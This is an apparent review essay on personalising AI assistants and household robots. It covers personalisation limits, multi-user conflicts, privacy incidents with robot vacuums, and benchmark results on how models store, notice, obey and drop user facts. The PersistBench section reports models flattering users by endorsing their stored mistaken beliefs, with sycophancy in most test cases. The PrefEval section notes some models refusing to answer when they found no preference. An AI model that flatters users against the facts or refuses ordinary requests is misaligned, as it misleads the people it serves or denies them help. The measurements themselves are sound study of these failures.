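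The user may also be indifferent. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) accepts that people sometimes have no fixed preference between two actions, and that not every preference has to become predictable. In that case a wrong guess does no harm, and the robot should act without asking. The paper also suggests matching the question to the missing information. An assistant that doesn't know someone's habits could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows their habits but not the current situation, it could ask whether they are working on the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant may do better to wait.

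### Preferences that appear only in action

Some preferences are hard to put into words in advance. Few people can say how close a robot should come until one approaches them. Shankar and colleagues therefore showed participants the robot's behaviour before asking for comments. EgoAsk asks what a cup is for while the user is drinking from it, and PARAssist observes which tasks people hand over before it suggests anything. CLIPR asks again when its decisions start to go wrong.

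These combined designs use behaviour to decide what to ask the user, then use the answer to interpret ambiguous behaviour such as clicks and purchases. For example, a shopping assistant could ask the man who buys peanut butter every week whether he eats it himself.

In a family, the person who answers the assistant's question may not be the person affected. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* proposes storing each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them. The assistant could then ask the person whose preference is missing. If two people disagree, it could point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. Compromise is sensible when deciding where to keep the mugs, but a child's allergy should not be open to it.

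## The case for limiting personalisation

Supporters of limiting personalisation argue that a model should sometimes leave a fact about its user unused. For example, someone with a peanut allergy who wants help with an essay on peanut farming doesn't need a warning about the allergy. Supporters also think a model should question or refuse to follow some preferences, even clearly stated ones.

### Personalisation within bounds

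Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) made an early, broad case for limiting personalisation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They pair benefits with risks because the same feature often produces both. For example, a more useful assistant can make its user more dependent on it.

Kirk and colleagues list six risks to individuals. Giving feedback takes effort, and companies benefit from this unpaid work. People may come to depend on the assistant, hear their own beliefs repeated, or treat it as human and confide too much. The system may also make assumptions about them based on their background, and it has to collect private information. The other five risks affect society: unequal access, political polarisation, malicious uses such as targeted fraud, job losses, and environmental harm from extra computing. Kirk and colleagues do not estimate how likely or serious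 each risk is.

One proposal has three tiers of limits, in which no tier can override the one above it. The top tier is the law, which rules out personalisation towards content such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right values and another might allow only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, including reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

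These tiers mainly determine what content a user may ask for. They help less in deciding whether an answer should draw on a given memory, because Kirk and colleagues leave memory largely to the user. An answer that is wrong, irrelevant or flattering is usually legal and within company policy, so the limits on such answers have to come from outside the tiers.

### Truth

A preference about how to present an answer should not change whether the answer is right. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common sense and academic subjects. They asked models each question with and without a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise explanations. When they added the preference, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) each got 5% of the questions they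 had previously answered correctly wrong, and Mistral (7 billion) got 26% wrong.

On short questions designed to expose common misconceptions, requests for clarity did the least damage, while requests for context or practical examples did more. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could make the model skip steps.

These rates probably overstate the harm, because they count right answers that turn wrong but not wrong answers that turn right. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest would get 85% right the first time. If any change to the prompt made it guess again, 4.4% of those correct answers would turn wrong. For a model that knows only half the answers, the figure would be 15%. Irrelevant preferences, such as those about travel or shopping, broke Llama's answers almost as often as relevant ones did (5.5%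 against 5.6%), which fits this explanation. Models with a preference to follow were also less likely to state the letter of their chosen option, which the scoring relied on.

A fairly simple remedy is to have the model answer without seeing the user's preference, then edit the answer in a second step to suit the user only where necessary. Okite and colleagues' system, Pref-Aligner, works this way, and with it Llama's breakage rate fell to about 1%.

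Writing a general answer and then lightly editing it for the user works well for preferences about style, but it would be dangerous for some user-specific facts. If an assistant lists the best Thai restaurants and then lightly edits the list for someone with a peanut allergy, the list may not include any safe restaurants. The assistant needs to know any fact that determines which answers are acceptable before it starts writing.

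### Relevance and flattery

Stored memories can also affect answers to unrelated questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life influences an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer.

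The benchmark has 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 stored statements about an invented user. Two hundred cases test for leakage and 200 for sycophancy. In the other 100, the model should use a stored statement, so it can't do well overall by ignoring them all. All the statements go into the model's instructions before the conversation starts. Another language model scores each answer for inappropriate influence. In the leakage and sycophancy cases, each model answers three times and fails the case if any answer is bad.

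| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 33.5% | 94% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 38% | 98.5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7 | 47% | 99% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5% | 97% | 10% |
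| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 96.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 61.5% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 99.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy. Memories about education leaked into answers about health especially often. Models also applied the user's characteristics to other people. For example, a model making this error could recommend only peanut-free restaurants for a friend who has no allergy because the user has one.

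Ordinary conversations go wrong much less often than this. A search procedure produced the cases by altering questions and memories and favouring the versions that made several models fail. A case also counts as failed if just one of three answers is bad, which raises the figures. A model that fails 53% of cases gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how much the cases vary in difficulty. For the median sycophancy rate, the range is 72–98%, so most individual answers to these questions were bad.

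Memory caused much of the leakage and sycophancy. Swapping memories between cases at random cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its former level, and removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversations in full, and that extracting the memories substantially increased the effect. This may be because extraction keeps the user's mistaken belief but drops the assistant's correction. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve even completely irrelevant items, and that models then attend to them too much.

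A strict filter reduces both leakage and sycophancy, but it also removes useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose similarity to the question was at least 0.6, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

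Supporters of personalisation can fairly reply that these are failures of judgement and that better models make fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 both used helpful memories well, but Grok leaked in 86% of cases and Claude in only 18%. Instructions also help. The best-balanced prompt told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. It preserved more useful personalisation than telling them to ignore memories by default. All the models are about a year old or older, so current ones may do better. Sycophancy looks like the harder problem, since even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of those cases.

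### Preferences that hide a risk

Satisfying a preference as stated can harm the user. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, give the example of a user who doesn't want to share their real-time location but does want to keep their family updated. An assistant could suggest a service that automatically sends a location pin whenever the user arrives somewhere. This respects the wording of the preference, but it creates a log of the user's movements.

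Their method trains a model to look for problems of this kind:

1. Language models play a panel of experts and write several chains of reasoning for each of 3,000 pairs of a preference and a request.
2. A strong model criticises each step and gives it a score.
3. A reward model learns to write the criticism first and then the score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on the scores for individual steps.

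Ordinary GRPO gives each answer one score, so if every answer in a batch scores the same, the model learns nothing from them. Scoring each step can still distinguish the answers. In an invented example, two answers both score 0.8 overall, but the step that considers who could see the location log scores 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. The mean for that step is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so training reinforces the first version with a value of +1 and discourages the second with −1.

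In a test of this method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 300 requests, a judge model found potentially misleading suggestions in 76% of the untrained model's answers, 50.3% when that model reasoned step by step, and 32.3% after the new training. Ordinary GRPO did slightly better, at 30.7%, a difference of about five answers. Training clearly reduced risky suggestions, but these results give no reason to think that the step-by-step criticism helped. The criticism was more useful for working out what the user really wanted, with a success rate of 76.3% compared with 70.3% for GRPO. On a second benchmark, the untrained model gave misleading answers about as rarely when it reasoned step by step (20.3%) as the trained model did (21.0%).

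Safety is also a reason to use more information about the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of answers that are safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group of users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that the risk of the same advice can depend on a person's circumstances. As with the peanut allergy, an assistant can protect these users only if it uses what it knows about them. Where safety is concerned, the limit on personalisation should therefore apply to preferences more than to facts.

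A limit on preferences can also become paternalistic. An adult may know about the location log and still like the convenience of the arrival pin. The risk falls mainly on the user, so the assistant should point out the log and let them decide. It has less reason to defer when the risk falls on someone else.

### Housemates, children and guests

A home assistant that suits one person can annoy another. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), one mother occasionally turned off the family's robot because its reminders, though relevant to others, distracted her. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports that robots had trouble sensing which family members were present. One participant said the robot sometimes came over during family arguments and told a joke to lighten the mood.

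Some systems settle conflicts with an arbitrary rule. A prompt in *MAP* (2025) tells a care robot to serve residents in alphabetical order when their preferences or schedules clash. This is predictable, but it always favours residents whose names come earlier in the alphabet. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, is more demanding. A robot fails if it simply carries out a request that would harm someone else's interests. It has to name the people affected, then suggest a compromise or an order of priority, or refuse.

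Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, offer a method for weighing people's reasons. In their example, a robot assesses the frailty of older patients, and the patient and the caregiver may disagree about whether to repeat a physical test that went wrong.

The robot represents the dispute as a graph of arguments. Each argument $a$ has a base score $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and it can support or attack an option or another argument. The robot first adds up the strengths $\sigma$ of everything that supports $a$ and subtracts the strengths of everything that attacks it:

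$$E_a = \sum_{b \text{ supports } a} \sigma(b) - \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} \sigma(b)$$

It then moves the base score towards 1 if the balance is positive and towards 0 if it is negative:

$$\sigma(a) = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E_a^2}{1+E_a^2} & \text{if } E_a > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E_a^2}{1+E_a^2} & \text{if } E_a \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In one case, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test, and the patient replies that they are short of time. All the base scores are 0.5. The balance for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 0.5, which gives it a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test.

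The patient then loses their balance. This supports a new argument, that the patient may fall, and raises its strength to 0.6. The net support for repeating drops to 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has a strength of 0.505, so the robot changes its decision without retraining. Users could in principle read the graph to see why the decision changed.

The method's main fault is that enough ordinary reasons can outweigh a danger. If the caregiver gave a third reason of the same weight, the option to repeat the test would have a strength of 0.57, and the robot would repeat it despite the risk of a fall. In the researchers' own calculations for a caregiver who wants to repeat the test and a patient who doesn't, the robot chose to repeat it in 11.7% of the combinations of arguments that included this risk.

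Civit and colleagues calculated outcomes for every combination but did not ask users whether the decisions seemed fair. They prepared the arguments in advance with health professionals and patients, because the robot can't yet extract them from speech. They warn that giving more weight to caregivers' medical arguments could reduce patients' autonomy.

Hard constraints fix the problem of outvoting. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user $i$ a benefit $U_i$ from an action and a priority weight $w_i$, and limits the choice to a set of permitted actions $\mathcal{F}$. With a simple weighted sum, the system solves

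$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Ordinary preferences belong in the sum, but a child's peanut allergy should determine $\mathcal{F}$, so that it applies regardless of how many people want satay. *Harness-MU* (2026) treats privacy the same way, ruling out any action that would reveal one user's information to an unauthorised person, however much it would please everyone else. The permissions still need to be set carefully, since a babysitter should be able to learn about the allergy.

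Supporters of personalisation would rather give everyone in the home their own profile. *HARMONI* (2026) keeps a separate profile and memory for each user and displays them on a screen. *CarryOn* (2026) tests whether a real robot keeps two users' profiles apart. Separate profiles should prevent many mistakes among people who live together, provided the robot can recognise who is speaking. They don't help when a guest has no profile or when two people want incompatible things.

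A family may also find it hard to change a robot's priorities by instruction. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 synthetic household scenes, each with several reasonable actions. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom chose actions that protected privacy. When told to put a different value first, they chose a suitable action only 13–25% of the time, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Training one of them on these scenes raised its score from 18% to 78%, so the manufacturer could fix this more easily than the family could.

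### Privacy in the home

*For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) distinguishes two privacy problems that arise when other people are near a robot. The robot may collect information about them, and they may see or hear information about its user. For example, a reminder to take an antidepressant that is useful when the user is alone becomes embarrassing in front of guests.

Babiloni (2026), in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, explains that even a robot vacuum records the layout and size of a home, its furniture and floor types, and the household's cleaning habits. Manufacturers can use this information to improve navigation, but also to build advertising profiles. Cameras add more serious risks. A development version of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed a woman on the toilet, and workers at a data-labelling company leaked the picture. iRobot said it had taken the images in a test programme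 with the participants' express consent. In 2024, researchers hacked an Ecovacs vacuum and looked through its camera. In Taiwan, a man used a robot vacuum to record his wife's affair and was sentenced to five months in prison for invading her privacy.

A more considerate robot may need to collect even more data. Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, built a simulated vacuum cleaner that takes ten pictures around a room and sends them to GPT-4o, which decides whether to clean. It waited while someone watched television and started when the person was only using a phone. These were informal observations in one living room, but they illustrate a trade-off between considerate behaviour and privacy. A vacuum on a timer wouldn't send pictures of the living room to another company, though it might interrupt the programme.

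Abbo and colleagues suggest running the model locally to reduce this problem. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) makes the same suggestion after a participant worried that commands to a cloud model might contain private information. Local processing keeps pictures away from cloud providers and data labellers, provided the robot doesn't upload them for some other reason. It would not have protected the woman in Taiwan, because the person who misused the robot was her husband. Some parents in *Designing Robots for Families* worried about young children undressing near the robot, and a robot that stored its pictures locally would still have pictures of them. A safer design would keep only a conclusion, such as "someone is watching television", and delete the image immediately.

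Guests have the least control. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that when major brands' privacy policies mention bystanders, it is typically in obscure disclaimers meant to make the device's owner responsible. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) recommends guest modes, blurred faces, pauses in recording during visits, and a way for bystanders to request deletion. Pausing is probably the best of these for guests, because to delete a guest's images the system first has to find them, which may require face recognition and therefore more data about the guest.

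In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to what private individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. This exemption doesn't cover companies that process data for them, so a manufacturer that receives images from a home has duties under the GDPR regardless of its privacy policy. It needs a legal basis for using the images, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and in many circumstances must delete them on request. Health information, including an allergy, has extra protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it. Guests have the same rights over their data as the owner does. A dinner guest who mentions a nut allergy within the robot's hearing has not given explicit consent, although they would probably want the robot to remember the allergy until the end of the meal.

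## Do models act on what they know about a user?

Storing a user's allergy helps them only if the model uses that information. Some people would give a shared model text about its user, and they expect the model to apply what it reads. Others doubt that it will, and would rather change the model's weights for each user to include the information.

As an invented case, suppose Leila tells her assistant in January that she has a peanut allergy. In March she asks it to order a Thai dinner. In September an allergist finds that the original test was wrong, and Leila tells the assistant that she can eat peanuts after all. To serve her well, the assistant needs four abilities:

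- **Recalling:** if Leila asks what she is allergic to, it answers correctly.
- **Noticing:** it connects the allergy with a dinner order that doesn't mention it.
- **Obeying:** it orders a dish without peanuts. An assistant that writes "since you avoid peanuts" and then orders satay has noticed the allergy but not obeyed it.
- **Dropping:** from September, it stops avoiding peanuts.

Leila's March dinner depends on the first three in sequence. If the assistant recalls the allergy 95% of the time, notices that it matters in 80% of those cases, and acts on it in 90% of the cases where it notices, the dinner is safe 68% of the time. Perfect recall would raise that only to 72%, so a developer who looked at the overall score and bought better storage would gain at most four percentage points.

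### Noticing

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, February 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs. Each pair has a user's preference and a later question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers separated the preference from the question with unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations.

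After ten turns of conversation, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed a plainly stated preference less than 10% of the time. The researchers also tried adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The table shows the results for questions about restaurants:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
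| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so Gemini must have been able to recall it after ten turns in at least 91% of cases. Without the reminder, Gemini failed mostly because it didn't use a preference it could recall. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer recall the preference. For o1-preview, nearly all failures at both lengths came from not using a preference it could recall.

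A judge model sorted the wrong answers by type, and the results fit this explanation. Without a reminder, models mostly gave generic recommendations that showed no awareness of the preference. When reminded, they sometimes named the preference correctly and then violated it. Some also invented preferences, or refused to answer because they couldn't find any.

Multiple-choice questions hide much of the difficulty. Six models picked the option that suited the user 42–74% of the time at about 3,000 tokens, compared with 25% for guessing, but the wording of the question made it clear that a preference mattered.

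These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. OpenAI reported a score of 71.3% on a different test for the ChatGPT memory it released in June 2026.

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) made relevant facts harder to notice by removing the verbal link between the fact and the later request. In the paper's example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about. The researchers discarded pairs in which the remark and the request were too similar in wording or meaning, and people checked that a helpful answer to each remaining request depended on the earlier remark. The researchers then placed the pairs in long conversations from LoCoMo, an older benchmark that mostly asks for facts directly.

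| System | Facts asked for directly | Earlier remark applied unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem, a memory system | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0, a memory system | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o with the best retriever | 45.3% | 15.6% |

GPT-4o did worse with every memory system and retriever than when it read the whole conversation. This is unsurprising for the retrievers, because the researchers had removed the pairs in which the remark resembled the request.

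The scores may overstate how often a user would be unhappy. Someone who asks about a TV series may only want to know if it is good, and an assistant that brings up the exam every time would be tiresome. PersistBench penalises models for a similar fault. But an allergy clearly matters when the user is ordering dinner.

### Choosing a good answer and writing one

Models also find it easier to recall a change in a user's life than to act on it. Jiang, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (April 2025) with a benchmark called PersonaMem. It follows 20 invented users through up to 60 conversations while their circumstances change. One user says they like pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and later asks for food recommendations. The model chooses among four replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information.

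The best models of the time, including GPT-4.5, scored about 52% overall. Models were right 60–70% of the time when recalling facts or describing how a preference had changed, but only 30–50% of the time when fitting an answer to the user's latest situation. For example, a model could accurately describe the history of someone's diet and still choose the wrong meal. Reasoning models such as o1 did no better.

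Newer models score much higher on a similar test, *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026), but most of the difference comes from the change of test. Its ten invented users reveal their preferences gradually through requests, feedback and corrections, and seldom state them outright. With a user's full history in the prompt, about 34,000 tokens, models picked the best of eight answers 76–88% of the time. Kimi K2.5 scored highest at 88.2%, 36 points above PersonaMem's 52%. But GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 78.0% on *PERMA*, so about ten points is a better estimate of the progress. Human experts scored 97.8%.

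Liu and colleagues also had seven retrieval and memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, write their own answers. A simulated user accepted an answer only if it completed the task and satisfied every relevant preference, and otherwise gave feedback. The table shows the range across the seven systems:

| Request | Picked the right option | First answer accepted | Accepted within two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
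| One area of life | 65.5–81.1% | 46.1–54.8% | 77.5–83.0% |
| Several areas | 60.5–73.2% | 20.4–33.1% | 52.9–65.6% |

In a multiple-choice question, the model can choose the right answer from a list instead of having to produce it. The rule that an answer must satisfy every preference also explains part of the fall. If a system satisfies each preference 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all three preferences in a request only 34% of the time.

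One round of feedback fixed many of the failures. That is good enough for planning a trip, where the user can reject a bad suggestion before paying for it, but not for making Leila's dinner, because she might not find out about the peanuts until she had eaten some.

### Obeying

To test only whether a model acts on what it knows about a user, a researcher can give it the right facts and see what it does. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) includes this test for agents that order deliveries, arrange services at shops and restaurants, and book travel. The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Evidence of these preferences is scattered through conversations and through logs of browsing, orders and reviews, which also contain plenty of irrelevant activity.

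The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks when it could read the user's full history, 45.4% when it had to keep its own notes, and 43.0% when a retriever chose the records. With the full history, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came second at 47.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro third at 47.2%.

Each model attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all four times on 33.7% of tasks, never on 33.6%, and sometimes on the rest. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded all four times on only about 6% of tasks. Most of its failures were systematic, so asking again would often not help.

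When the researchers supplied the correct preferences, the scores rose only modestly:

| Model family | Average with full history | With the correct preferences supplied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Agents still failed about half the tasks when they had been told what the user wanted. Some of these failures came from problems such as misusing a tool, rather than from ignoring the user's preferences. Other tasks require the agent to find missing information before acting, and Claude models averaged only 27.4% on these. Testing a version of each task without personal preferences would show how much of the failure comes from such causes. In an analysis of two DeepSeek models working from the history, however, most errors did concern preferences. The agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user, as one would expect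 from training on pooled preferences.

All these models came out before the summer of 2026, and today's are considerably more capable, so current scores are probably higher, though it is hard to guess by how much. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models gained less here than they do in coding or mathematics, and that extra reasoning did not consistently help. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 45.6% to 47.2% but lowered Kimi K2.6's from 37.8% to 29.3%.

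*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) seems to point the other way. This benchmark simulates 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten invented users. The users never state anything about themselves outright, so a memory system has to infer, for example, a weekly grocery run from scattered records. The researchers sampled failures from five memory systems and found that in more than 93% of the sampled failures, the memory had supplied irrelevant, incomplete or confused evidence. The model that writes the answer had clear and complete evidence in only 2–7%. The researchers conclude that improving memory would help far more than improving that model.

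That percentage depends on how often the evidence is complete. Suppose, as an invented example, that a memory supplies complete evidence for 100 of 1,000 requests, and the model fails 40 of those and 700 of the other 900. Only about 5% of all failures occur with complete evidence, yet the model fails 40% of the time when it has everything it needs. If better memory supplied complete evidence more often, failures of this kind would make up a larger share of the total.

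The tasks also differ in how much they require beyond knowing about the user. A task in *DynamicMem* might be to create a reminder about the user's usual Sunday shopping, and an assistant that knows the time and place has almost finished. An agent in *VitaBench 2.0* has to respect several preferences through a series of searches and bookings. Similarly, household robots that used POLAR's memory had to find the right shoes as well as know whose they were.

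### Dropping

A model that correctly recalls and follows a fact about a user still makes a mistake if the fact is out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, April 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Memora, which simulates a week, a month or a quarter of conversations for each of ten invented users. A quarter contains about 2,000 conversations and 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember, 37% of which revise or delete something. In one example, a user enjoys Christopher Nolan's films in January, tires of them in February and prefers clever comedies by March, so an assistant asked for a film at that point should suggest something like *The Grand Budapest Hotel*.

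Most earlier tests checked only whether an answer contained the right information. Memora also checks that it leaves out what is no longer true:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - F)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{present}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

$P$ is the share of current facts that the answer reflects, and $F$ is the share of obsolete facts that it avoids. The two $N$s are the numbers of current and obsolete facts that the test checks for.

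Suppose Leila asks for a week of dinner ideas in October. The answer should reflect three current facts, including her budget, and should no longer reflect her peanut allergy, so λ is ¼. A plan that gets the three facts right but still avoids peanuts scores 1 − ¼, or 0.75. The formula doesn't account for how much harm an outdated fact can do. That score seems fair here, because she only misses some dishes she might enjoy. But a plan full of satay would get the same score if she had instead developed a peanut allergy in September and the outdated fact was that she loves satay.

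The next table gives scores out of 100 for recommendations. The three memory systems at the bottom all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| System | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 52.4 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 43.4 | 44.9 | 50.8 |
| MemoBase | 68.9 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| MemoryOS | 62.6 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
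| LangMem | 48.9 | 44.1 | 33.9 |

The memory systems got worse as the history grew, while the models that read the conversations directly held steady. Those models weren't necessarily good at dropping old facts, because three months of conversations don't fit in their input, so they lost current facts along with obsolete ones. The deduction for obsolete information, summed over Memora's three kinds of task, fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points for models without extra reasoning and rose from 18.2 to 29.5 points for memory systems.

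Uddin and colleagues also read 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system. Sixteen relied on outdated information, and seven used only some of the user's preferences. In one case, the system recommended a historical biography to a reader who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels.

Memory systems were much better at plain recall. Over a week, A-Mem scored 71.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 25.3, though A-Mem fell to 40.8 over a quarter. Every system struggled to combine facts, such as when working out whether a user who has spent $45.50 and $30.25 on groceries is still within a $100 budget. None scored above 30 on such questions, even over a week, mostly because they failed to find all the relevant entries.

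Keeping a fact and replacing one seem to require opposite approaches. In *DynamicMem*, systems that only add new records picked up changes quickly but lost track of long-standing facts. Systems that merge and summarise records kept stable facts better but mixed old and new versions. A system that merges records is therefore more likely to remember Leila's allergy in March, but also more likely to keep avoiding peanuts in October. Recording a date and a status for each fact, as some graph memories do, would avoid this trade-off for facts that the user states outright.

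Preferences that users never state are harder to keep up to date. As the history grew from 3 to 15 months, all five systems' scores for reconstructing the user's current profile fell, by 4.4 to 16.7 points. Preferences accounted for most of the decline, and A-Mem's score for them fell by 26.5 points. Scores for habits held up well because each repetition, such as a Saturday shopping trip, provides new evidence of the routine, while an allergy mentioned only once isn't reinforced in this way.

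### Remedies on the same task

Most of these tests compare ways of storing information for one shared model. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026), Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompts with changes to the model itself, for the same requests and people. They used 152 real Americans' answers to a survey that measures how much each person cares about 19 values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The requests ask for advice about dilemmas in which two values conflict.

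Their system first works out which values matter for the request. A language model gives each value $v$ a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by $u_v$, which measures how far the person's rating of that value lies above or below their own average:

$$s_v = u_v\, r_v$$

It then selects the two values with the highest scores after weighting by relevance. In an invented example, someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a risky one scores 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for security, 0.8 for caring about others and −0.5 for achievement. Security and achievement have a relevance of 1, caring has 0.5 and tradition has 0. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2 for security, 0.4 for caring, 0 for tradition and −0.5 for achievement, so the system selects security and caring. It leaves out tradition, the person's most important value, because tradition has no bearing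 on the question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of using the selected values. A targeted prompt names them and lists up to two relevant values the person cares little about. Activation steering adds a direction for each selected value to the model's internal activations as it writes. The third method loads a DPO-trained adapter for each selected value.

Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The main score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A judge model also rated the reasoning in each answer out of 5. The results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

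| Method | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

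Demographic details did not help here. The full profile improved the match by 0.161, while the targeted prompt improved it by 0.241 with less information. Selecting information may not explain the whole difference, since the two prompts also gave different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did better with the targeted prompt, scoring 0.354 compared with 0.214 for the full profile.

Readers may notice the differences less. When 51 people rated answers on a six-point scale, the targeted prompt raised the apparent emphasis on the selected values only from 4.44 to 4.62. But the loss of quality may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Human raters rated the reasoning 3.88 with adapters and prompt combined, slightly below the 4.10 they gave the unpersonalised model.

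### What this means for the two camps

For people who prefer a shared model, the main lesson is that the system should select the facts that bear on the request and tell the model to use them. If the system only adds the profile to the prompt, the model may not use the relevant facts. But selection is risky for a fact like Leila's allergy. If the classifier gives the allergy a relevance of 0, the product is 0 however severe the allergy is, and the model never receives it. This is another reason to attach critical facts to every request.

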